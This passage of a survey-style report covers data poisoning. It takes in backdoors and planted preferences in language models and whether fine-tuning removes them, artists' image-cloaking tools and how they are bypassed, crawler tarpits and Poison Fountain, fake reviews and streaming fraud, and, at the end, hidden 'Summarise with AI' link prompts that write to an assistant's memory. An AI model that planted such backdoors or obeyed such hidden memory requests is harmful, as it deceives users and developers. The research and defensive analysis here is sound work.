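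With the other 20, they compared the probability the model gave an answer favouring the attacker's brand with the probability it gave the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model should give the attacker's version the higher probability about half the time. They tested each model after pretraining, then again after fine-tuning it on clean chat and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added when it made up 0.1% of the tokens.

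| Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The largest pretrained model preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning reduced this 19-point gap to 2.6 points. The gap after fine-tuning was 2.3 points at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%. Because a hundred times as much poison made no consistent difference, the remaining gap is probably either a small fixed effect or noise.

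The attack also requires far more text than 250 documents. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of them takes 52 million tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is roughly a million comments in the finished training set, and at HalfLife's survival rates an attacker would have to post about 26 million. The lowest poisoning rate would take about 260,000 posted comments. It moved the pretrained model by a surprisingly large 11 points, but only 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning.

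### Why some poison outlasts fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues found that false preferences did persist in fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters, at the same 0.1% rate and with a similar test. The two studies differed in their training text, their fine-tuning examples and the amount of text used for a model of a given size. Zhang and colleagues also planted 100 preferences and false facts, while Graf and colleagues tested three pairs of brands. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Both groups measured which of two ready-made answers a model gave the higher probability, not what it would recommend to a customer who asked about cars.

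A preference for Citroën affects answers to ordinary questions, which are what chat fine-tuning covers. A backdoor shows itself only after a trigger that clean fine-tuning examples don't contain, so those examples do little to remove it.

This would explain why the gibberish attack persisted. It would also explain why Zhang and colleagues' attack on safety training failed, if teaching a model to refuse harmful requests changes its answers to them whether or not the trigger is there. Zhang and colleagues mention another possible reason, that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. With the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful instructions.

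Hu and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely too much on this explanation. Their clean later training included computer tasks like those in which the backdoor appeared, yet in the largest model the attack success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of that training and 92.7% after the last. When they wrote the planted documents in a different style, the final rate was 3.2%, so the wording of the poison can matter as much as the later training.

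It is also unclear how the poison's effect changes as models grow. After fine-tuning, the effect increased with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments and decreased with size in the brand test, while Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern for most of their attacks. All three studies used models with at most 7 billion parameters. I expect simple backdoors to remain possible in much larger models, but these experiments are a poor basis for predicting how well any particular backdoor would survive a company's later training.

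### When clean data strengthens the poison

Extra clean data made almost no difference to the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it made the attack work.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment builds on the odd earlier finding that a model can pick up a habit from another copy of itself by training on text unrelated to that habit. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned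 Michael, and never when it didn't.

Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so more training was not the cause. Another test varied the poisoned share of a fixed set of 30,000 training examples. The backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were.

The toy shop helps explain this. If the shop had only the 100 planted ratings, all five stars and all for products with the made-up word, the data would not show whether the high ratings were due to the word or to the shop's products in general. The 900 genuine ratings show that the word is responsible, because they are for products without it and average three stars. Similarly, the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name Michael. From these lists alone, the model learns to connect German with the number task,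 and an ordinary chat about something else contains no number task to trigger the German. The clean lists show that the task does not go with German, so the name is the remaining explanation.

Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model. The share of the habit that appears in a chat containing the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists connecting the habit with the task and with the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 76%. They chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, so the nearness to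 the measured 72% is not independent support.

The formula also shows why the type of clean data matters. If $q$ is zero, extra clean data changes nothing, and in the German experiment general instruction examples produced no backdoor. The attack still needs a minimum amount of poison, which for Qwen3-8B was about 500 examples even with 100,000 clean ones.

The effect also appears outside number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label 7. The patch made it misread 9.8% of the digits it had not seen poisoned. After they added 9,000 clean digits of the same kinds, the figure rose to 60.5%. In a third setting, they trained a model on examples of a model cheating on tasks. Adding clean examples raised its rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only under the instruction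 that had accompanied the cheating.

Clean data does not always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which it weakened the poison, and one of their own models learned the backdoor without any clean data when given enough poisoned examples. They fine-tuned only small models and did not test pretraining. Clean data may work differently in pretraining, because in their experiments adding more of it began to weaken the backdoor once a training batch (the group of examples processed in one step) contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens would be spread far more thinly than that.

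A company might test a purchased fine-tuning dataset by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing in its own clean examples of the same task.

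## Artists and website owners who poison scraped data, 2023 to 2026

Some people poison training data openly, either to protect their own work or to damage AI systems in general. An illustrator who posts a portfolio online has no easy way to keep it out of an image generator's training set. A site owner can use robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to ask them to stay away, but they can ignore it. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, point out that larger companies have promised to respect these requests, smaller ones have no incentive to do so, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether a company complies. *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (2024), a post on a law journal's blog, adds that many working artists lack the time, means or knowledge for a long lawsuit, but still control what they share and what they add to it.

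### Glaze hides a style

*Glaze* (2023) introduced a tool against style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures until it can make new ones in the same style. Before posting a picture, the artist runs it through Glaze, which adds small changes that people are not meant to notice. A model that trains on the altered pictures learns the wrong style.

Generators such as Stable Diffusion work on compressed versions of pictures. An encoder turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder can turn such a list back into a picture. Glaze adjusts the pixels until the encoder's numbers decode to a picture in a different style. A visitor to the site might see a charcoal portrait while the model trains on something closer to an oil painting. The method is related to feature collision, which made a cat picture resemble a dog to the model.

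Glaze affects only people who fine-tune a model on the protected pictures, and it is designed for cases where most of the pictures they use are protected. It has almost no effect on a model trained on billions of other images.

### Nightshade changes what a word means

Shan and colleagues built Nightshade to damage the base model, so that everyone who uses it gets worse results. They began by observing that even a huge dataset has few examples of most things. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of nouns each appear in fewer than 240,000 captions, or 0.04% of the total.

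Suppose an artist wants a generator to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. Nightshade picks captions that are clearly about dogs and asks an open image generator for "a photo of a cat", which gives very typical cats. It then takes a genuine dog photo $x$ that fits one of the captions and looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\|^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

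where $x^a$ is one of the generated cats and $F$ is the part of the model that turns an image into numbers. LPIPS estimates how different the altered photo looks to a person, and the second term penalises any change above the limit $p$. The finished example is a photo of a dog with a caption about a dog, so this is clean-label poisoning. Genuine dog photos vary a great deal and pull the model in many directions, whereas the poisoned ones all pull it towards the same typical cat.

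In the main tests, Shan and colleagues continued training three existing generators on 100,000 images plus the poisoned ones. They counted an attack as successful when a classifier did not recognise the requested object or style in the generated image, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models. With 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. Fewer than 100 were enough to control what the newest model, Stable Diffusion XL, drew for a chosen word. An attack with plainly mislabelled pictures needed 750 images to succeed 85% of the time.

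The figure of 100 images depends on how much genuine data the poison has to outweigh. About 0.1% of captions mention "dog", so a set of 100,000 images would include only about 100 with that word. When the researchers trained a smaller model from scratch, the number of poisoned images they needed grew in proportion to the number of genuine images on related subjects, at about 2%. LAION-Aesthetic has about 620,000 images related to "dragon", so at that ratio an attack on the word would take roughly 12,500 poisoned images. A simple backdoor in language models took only 250 documents, because genuine data does not compete with a made-up trigger. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, so its users may still be able to produce 12,500 images, but only if many of them attack the same word in the same way.

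The damage also spreads to related words. Poisoning "dog" spoiled pictures of puppies and huskies, and poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled imitations of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 subjects with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL got worse at drawing every subject, including those they had not poisoned. But those 25,000 images made up a fifth of the training data in that round, a share no group of artists could expect to reach in a scrape of the whole web.

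Shan and colleagues also tested whether a developer could filter out poisoned images. A filter that compared pictures with their captions caught 89% of the plainly mislabelled images but only 47% of Nightshade's, and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. They argue that a better filter would also help artists, because a developer who discarded every Nightshade image would no longer be training on their work.

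### Whether the protection survives

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five living. Even before they tried to defeat Glaze, its protection weakened considerably because they used a different standard fine-tuning script from the one its makers had tested.

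Their simplest methods changed the pictures before training. One was to add random noise and then run an upscaler, a model that enlarges images. The upscaler had been trained on noisy images, so it removed the noise and much of the protection. Crowd workers then compared the resulting imitations with those from a model trained on unprotected originals. Hönig and colleagues concluded that people could easily bypass all three tools, and that the imitations could be indistinguishable in quality from those made with unprotected art. The judges were not artists because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed the tools' limits.

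Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which protects against these particular methods. Hönig and colleagues say updates cannot solve the underlying problem, because artists have to act first. Once a forger has downloaded a picture, the protection on that copy cannot be updated, and the forger can wait for a better way to remove the protection.

Later work supports them. *LightShed*, a 2025 attack, works against both Nightshade and Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed estimates the changes a tool made to a picture, subtracts them, and scores how likely the picture is to have been protected. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that forgers no longer need a special program. They gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models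 with an instruction such as "Denoise this image". This worked in eight case studies covering six kinds of protection, some of them watermarks rather than artists' tools. In a comparison on pictures protected with Mist, people preferred the results to LightShed's. The researchers also tried to design protection that would resist their own method, and failed. More capable image models were better at removing protection, so the problem is likely to get worse for artists.

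This evidence is strongest against Glaze, because a forger needs to clean only a few pictures. Cleaning every picture in a dataset of billions would be expensive, although a developer could scan for protected pictures and drop them.

### Tarpits and Poison Fountain

Website owners have their own tools for text. More than a million customers of the web company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied poison in pretraining). A tarpit instead lets the crawler in and feeds it worthless pages for as long as it keeps requesting them.

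Nepenthes and Iocaine are two tarpits from January 2025. Nepenthes writes its pages with a Markov chain, which chooses each word according to which words tend to follow the previous ones in a sample text, so short phrases look normal but the whole makes no sense. Each page links to more pages, and Nepenthes sends them to the crawler slowly to slow it down. Iocaine stands in front of an existing website and answers suspected crawlers with titles, strings of words and links.

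Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into their own copy of the tarpit Iocaine and into an ordinary site with matching page size and links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request revealed an average of 4.37 new addresses, and 5,053 had not been visited when the researchers stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth, and any effect on a trained model is a side effect.

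Poison Fountain, which attracted press attention in January 2026, aims to damage AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. Website owners set their servers to pass crawlers' requests on to a central feed, which generates new text or code each time. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any action by the website owners.

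The output reads like technical documentation, news or working programs but contains errors. One sports report mentions the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. One program has two branches swapped, so it writes an empty value when there is something to save.

According to SC World's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research showing that an attacker needs very little poisoned data. But the 250 documents in that research all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. When Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, every error they confirmed by hand appeared only once. A model is unlikely to memorise a mistake that appears once among millions of correct examples, so I doubt we can infer much about Poison Fountain from the 250-document result.

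### What reached the public archives

Zhang and colleagues searched for the tools' output in Common Crawl. They used Reddit posts to find eight public addresses where people said a tool was running. They downloaded all the pages that Common Crawl had saved from those addresses in its six crawls from January to June 2026 and checked whether a tool had written each one.

Three addresses had supplied 564 distinct documents. Nepenthes accounted for 495, a home-made tarpit on a blogger's site for 55, and the Poison Fountain feed for 14. The tools' developers ran all three addresses. One independent copy of Poison Fountain had no record in Common Crawl. The researchers excluded another 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer because no Reddit post had mentioned those sites. Even with them, the total is tiny beside the 2.1 billion pages in the June crawl alone.

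They then searched FineWeb, a public collection of pretraining text filtered from Common Crawl, to see whether any of this had reached it. FineWeb ends in June 2025, so of the three addresses only Nepenthes could appear in it. They scanned the FineWeb documents from two crawls that had captured 36 Nepenthes pages and found one of those pages. Its text places the Red Sox "against the Dutch" and "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". Its timestamp matched that of Common Crawl's copy to the second, and FineWeb's language filter had scored the page as 98.5% likely to be English.

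This is good evidence that a tarpit page can get into a real pretraining dataset, but it does not show any effect on a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the tools' output, and AI companies do not publish what their crawlers collect or how they filter it. Press reports of successful poisoning can also confuse training with retrieval. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes groups that got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies, an error that retrieval alone could explain.

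### Why the filters miss the errors

Three members of Zhang's team checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand for invented software functions, misused real ones, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one of these defects in 109 of 164 pieces of code (66.5%) and in 110 of 158 texts (69.6%). They then ran the code through the public filters that developers used to build StarCoder2, an open code-writing model. The filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the hand-checked code that the filters kept, 65.2% had a defect, almost the same share as before filtering.

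The StarCoder2 filters remove near-duplicates, machine-generated files, files with very long lines and files with too few letters and digits. Poison Fountain's code passes because it looks right. 99.7% of it is syntactically valid, and it refers to missing libraries less often than a standard collection of real code does. Finding the swapped branches would require working out what the program should do. Removing duplicates doesn't help much either, since 98% of the responses the researchers collected from the feed were unique.

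The comparison has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues give no defect rate for ordinary GitHub code, which has bugs of its own, so it is unclear how much worse the planted code is. And StarCoder2 trained on files from code repositories, not on web pages, so the planted code would first have to get into a repository. A tool called Slopinator already automates uploading poisoned code to GitHub.

Text was less likely to pass the filters used to build three public pretraining datasets, but not because of its errors. The table shows how much of each kind of material passed.

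| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

The rule that most words must contain a letter caused 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. It removed even more of the genuine documentation, because technical writing is full of numbers and symbols. Filters are also more likely to keep well-punctuated pages. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the blogger's tarpit and filled it with their own Markov text, and FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the pages. When they removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, the share fell to 16.4%.

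Trained classifiers, which some developers use to judge quality, seem to have the same weakness. One that rates the educational value of a page gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's own documents, probably because documentation looks educational. Six language models were also asked to find the errors. The best agreed with the human labels much less often than the human checkers agreed with one another, although none of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026.

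### Self-defence or sabotage

Defenders of poisoning see it as a response to people who have already ignored a refusal. Shan and colleagues hope it will make unlicensed scraping risky enough that companies negotiate for licences instead. *In the face of rampant AI, is ‘data poisoning’ a new form* (Tanner, Vered and Cadman, 2026, reprinted on the discussion site SoylentNews) compares it to civil disobedience and to workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. Thomson, an Australian researcher in visual communication, suggests seeing it as an answer to an intrusion on artists' moral rights.

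This argument fits Glaze well, because the cloak affects only people who train on the artist's pictures. It fits Poison Fountain less well. The feed returns generated text for every address, including its own robots.txt, so a crawler that checks that file for permission gets more poison. Deterrence works only if companies that respect a refusal escape the penalty. A site owner could publish a clear refusal and send only the crawlers that ignore it to the feed, but the feed doesn't require this. The project's stated aim is also to damage AI itself, and obtaining consent would not resolve that objection.

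The main objection is that the harm may fall on people who scraped nothing. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". A spoiled picture of a dog is a nuisance, but a small business that uses AI-written code could lose records to a bug like the swapped branches, and a patient could act on false medical advice. Defenders can fairly reply that a company is responsible for checking strangers' data before training on it and selling the result to hospitals, but someone who planted errors hoping to do damage still shares the blame.

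On present evidence, the tools probably do little harm to third parties or AI companies. Supporters can't easily claim both that the poison is a serious deterrent and that no user will notice it. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a post on a Polish digital humanities blog, accepts that people can manipulate AI systems but finds it hard to call this resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Scientific American reports that cloaking tools have given some artists peace of mind, but experts warn that the tools won't protect anyone's livelihood in the long term.

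The law is unsettled. HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* found no direct precedent on Nightshade and said a developer would probably compare it to knowingly spreading a computer virus. The relevant US statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program or information and thereby intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorisation. An artist who alters pictures on a personal site could argue that the company came and took them. A court might find intent more easily with Poison Fountain, whose stated aim is to do damage.

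Tanner and colleagues also consider the legal status of individuals who poison data unclear. They think US or UK computer-misuse law might apply, and that interfering with a model would probably breach the AI company's terms of service. The European Union's AI Act requires appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning.

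## Fake reviews, fake streams and pages written for AI assistants, 2018 to 2026

Data manipulation for money is much better documented in live products than manipulation by protesting artists and website owners. Economists have watched sellers buy reviews on Amazon, and a US court has sent a man to prison for faking music streams. Most of these people want customers or royalties and may never think about machine learning. But the systems that rank products and recommend songs learn from ratings, purchases and plays, so the fakes can become training data.

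### How sellers buy reviews on Amazon

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) reports what research assistants found in the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Totals across groups overstate the trade, because the same people appear in several groups.

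The reviewer finds the product on Amazon, buys it at full price and posts a five-star review, then the seller refunds the money through PayPal. About 15% of the products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24. Amazon marks such a review as a "verified purchase" because the reviewer did buy the product. Sellers accept only American accounts that have posted reviews before. Researchers running shilling experiments in the 2000s had to invent user histories, but these reviewers already have real ones. Their searches, clicks and purchases also look like any other customer's.

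He and colleagues worked out how many extra genuine sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review:

$$Q=\frac{1-\lambda+\tau+F+c}{\lambda-c}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, $\tau$ is sales tax (6.56% on average), $F$ is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and $c$ is Amazon's commission, which is 8% or 15% for most products. The top line is what the seller loses on the reviewer's purchase, and the bottom line is the profit on a genuine sale. For a $25 product with an 8% commission and no extra payment to the reviewer, the formula gives these results:

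| Cost to make | Cost of one fake review | Profit on a genuine sale | Extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $24.37 | $3 | 8.1 |
| $15 | $19.37 | $8 | 2.4 |
| $10 | $14.37 | $13 | 1.1 |
| $5 | $9.37 | $18 | 0.5 |

Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price, though this calculation leaves out the risk that Amazon bans the seller. The same calculation may also explain why He and colleagues expected few sellers to buy bad reviews for a rival's product. The attacker would have to pay the rival's full price, and the benefit would be shared among all competing products.

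### What the reviews did to sales

The researchers followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Few of the products were new or badly rated. The typical product had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products.

Once recruitment began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, the weekly average rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. These figures do not show that the reviews caused the extra sales, because many sellers cut their prices and bought advertising at the same time.

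Amazon then accidentally supplied an experiment. In mid-March 2020 it deleted reviews in far larger numbers than usual, and 74 of the products had started recruiting at about that time. Their sellers had tried to buy reviews like everyone else but got little lasting increase. He and colleagues compared them with the 1,307 products whose sellers had started at other times:

$$\text{effect}=(y_{\text{after}}-y_{\text{before}})_{\text{others}}-(y_{\text{after}}-y_{\text{before}})_{\text{unlucky}}$$

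where $y$ is the logarithm of a product's sales rank, its place in Amazon's list of best-sellers, so a lower number is better. The unlucky products' figure rose by 0.198, which means their rank got about 22% worse. That fits the finding that sellers tend to start recruiting when sales are falling. The others' figure fell by 0.177, an improvement of about 16%. The difference is −0.375, so the fake reviews left a product's rank about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been.

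The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 74 unlucky products, and its margin of error runs from about 14% to 45%. The unlucky products were also older and started with more reviews, so the researchers matched them with similar products. When they reran the analysis as if the mass deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later, the effect disappeared, as expected if the deletion was responsible. A better rank does not translate directly into units sold, but this is still strong evidence that fake ratings change what people buy in a live shop.

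The gains did not last. In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a short summary of the work, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio report that the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in the eight weeks after recruitment stopped. One-star reviews became more common, apparently because buyers felt cheated. This was especially true for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruitment began. After two months, more than 20% of those products' new ratings were one star.

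Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the study, and the deletions seemed well targeted. However, Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, with a median of 53 days, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less. Any system that trains on new ratings every day would have trained on the fake ones long before Amazon removed them.

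The products also moved up in Amazon's search results when sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, and they kept most of that gain for at least two months after recruitment stopped, even as their sales and ratings fell. He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could penalize such products by lowering their search position. Outsiders cannot tell whether the products were slow to drop in the results because of a trained model or a slow-moving count of past sales.

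### Blocked reviews and the law

Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. The review site Trustpilot says it removed 4.5 million that year, about 7% of all the reviews it received. These counts are a poor guide to how many fake reviews get through, because they rise both when fraudsters try more often and when filters improve.

Governments first pursued individual sellers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case over paid fake reviews in February 2019, against a firm that sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon, and Britain's competition authority opened an investigation in May 2020. In August 2024 the FTC issued a general rule, which took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist, including AI-generated ones, and from paying for reviews that are required to be positive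 or negative. It also bans the sale of fake followers and views, and lets the agency seek a fine for each knowing violation. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it suspected of breaking the rule.

The rule does not make a website responsible merely for hosting customers' reviews, so the sites' own filters still matter. Fines may also be hard to collect because many sellers appear to be outside the US. He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

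### How fake plays turn into royalties

Music streaming offers a more direct way to make money from fake behaviour. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists by their share of all plays, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. If a service pays out $R$ in a month with $S$ plays in total, an artist with $s$ plays receives

$$R\,\frac{s}{S}$$

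Suppose a service pays $1 million for 200 million genuine plays, or half a cent each. If someone adds 2 million fake plays, the same $1 million is split across 202 million plays. The fraudster collects about $9,900, and everyone else's income drops by about 1%, too little for any single artist to notice.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used fake accounts to stream his own songs from 2017 to 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), he paid people to register accounts under invented names, had as many as 10,000 active at times, and used programs to make them play his songs continuously. In an October 2017 email to himself, Smith calculated that 1,040 accounts playing 636 songs a day each would produce 661,440 plays a day, worth about $3,300 at half a cent per play.

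No person plays 636 songs a day, or one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds without sleep. Smith was more worried about the total plays for each song. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. To spread out the plays, he needed far more songs than he owned, and from 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands a week. In 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion plays, which would still average many thousands for each of his hundreds of thousands of songs.

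One of Smith's distributors warned him about a suspicious song in March 2018, and in October it told him that it planned to remove all his releases after several services reported abuse. In March 2019 a streaming service also concluded that he had committed fraud. Smith denied everything each time and carried on for another five years. In April 2023 his songs received 81 million plays from family subscriptions on YouTube Music, nearly nine times as many as all of Taylor Swift's, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

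Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On 6 October the court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and he must repay almost $8.1 million. Prosecutors had asked for 46 months, according to MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about*. WFAE calls this the first US federal criminal case over streaming fraud.

### When fake plays reach the recommender

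A music service also logs each play as evidence of what people like, and models such as Yandex's train on those logs within the hour. Smith's case proved fraud, but prosecutors did not have to show that his plays changed anyone's recommendations, and there is reason to think the effect was small. When accounts play only one person's songs, a collaborative filtering system groups those songs together, so it should recommend them mainly to other fake accounts. To reach real listeners, a fraudster would have to play the songs alongside music that real people choose, as the 2017 experiment on YouTube paired obscure videos with popular ones, but Smith earned nothing from playing other people's songs.

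A fraudster who sells plays to musicians has more reason to mix them with plays of popular music, because a customer may want listeners as well as royalties. According to the indictment, Smith tried to sell his plays as a service early on.

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on how common this is. In October 2026 it announced that it was receiving nearly 90,000 entirely AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, as Clubic's *Marre de la musique générée par IA ?* (2026) reports. These tracks get only 1% to 3% of plays, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of plays were fraudulent, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

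Together, these percentages suggest that most streaming fraud does not involve AI music. If AI tracks receive 1% to 3% of plays and 85% of those are fake, then fake plays of AI tracks would make up 0.9% to 2.6% of all plays. That is roughly a tenth to a third of the 8% of all plays that are fake. The calculation is rough because the fraud figures are for 2025 and the share of plays is more recent.

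Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists, which also stops fake plays from promoting them there. Its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000, or about 180 a day at the current rate, and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. By contrast, in a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% failed to tell two AI songs from a real one.

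The detector examines the sound, so it cannot tell whether anybody was listening. Deezer says it removes fraudulent plays of human-made music from the royalty calculation. It does not say whether it also removes them from its recommender's training data, and a company could easily do the first without the second if different teams run the two systems.

### Fans who reorder their playlists

Some people influence recommendations without fake accounts or money. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studied fans who agree to add one song by a little-known artist to playlists they already own. The researchers simulated this with a recommender that Deezer had released publicly, which learns from the order of songs in playlists to predict the next one.

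The fans gain their advantage by choosing where to put the song. In one strategy they place it directly after a song that few other playlists contain. The training data has few examples of what follows that rare song, so a few matching playlists are enough to make the model recommend the fans' song next. The made-up word in the toy shop worked for the same reason. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as other songs that appeared equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs hardly changed overall.

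This fits the definition of data poisoning, but it is much harder to call the fans attackers. They are real listeners with their own playlists, and they want other people to hear the song. Deezer's and Spotify's editors also choose which artists to promote, and listeners don't vote on those choices. But the list of recommendations has a fixed length, so each place the fans win for their artist displaces another, who may be just as obscure and have fewer organised fans.

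The difference would be clearer if a record label paid the same people to make the same changes, because listeners could reasonably feel deceived, as they would by a bought review. But the playlists would be identical, so a service could not distinguish paid groups from unpaid ones using its training data alone, and a rule against any coordinated change would catch both.

### Fake users that write their own reviews

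The fake profiles of the 2000s followed simple rules, and their ratings often made them detectable. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu et al., 2025) describes Agent4SR, which uses a language model to give each fake user a set of tastes, choose items that suit those tastes, and write the ratings and reviews. It also mentions features of the promoted item in reviews of unrelated items, so that a recommender that uses review text begins to associate them. The attacker needs little knowledge of the site. In laboratory tests on public datasets, Agent4SR promoted its target more effectively and was harder to detect than earlier attacks that needed equally little knowledge.

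Fake reviews cost very little to write with a language model. A fake film reviewer with 50 reviews of 60 words each needs 3,000 words, or about 4,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs 4 cents, and 1,000 such reviewers would cost $40. Typing the same reviews at 40 words a minute would take a person about 1,250 hours.

But writing was only part of the cost. On Amazon, a bought review of the product above costs the seller about $19, including $15 to make the product and the rest in sales tax and fees. Language models don't reduce any of that. Smith paid people to fill in registration forms, and from about 2020 to 2023 he moved $1.3 million into a company that supplied debit cards for his accounts. Language models therefore help fakers most on services where anyone can post a review or rating without buying anything. Services like these that relied on clumsy or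 repetitive text to spot fakes have lost much of their protection.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Advertisers have also started to target AI assistants directly. Microsoft (2026) found "AI recommendation poisoning" prompts in email links and traced them to a feature of most assistants, which accept links that open a new chat with a question already filled in. A company can put such a link behind a "Summarise with AI" button and include a hidden request that the assistant remember the company. If the assistant saves the request, it treats the request as the user's own in later chats.

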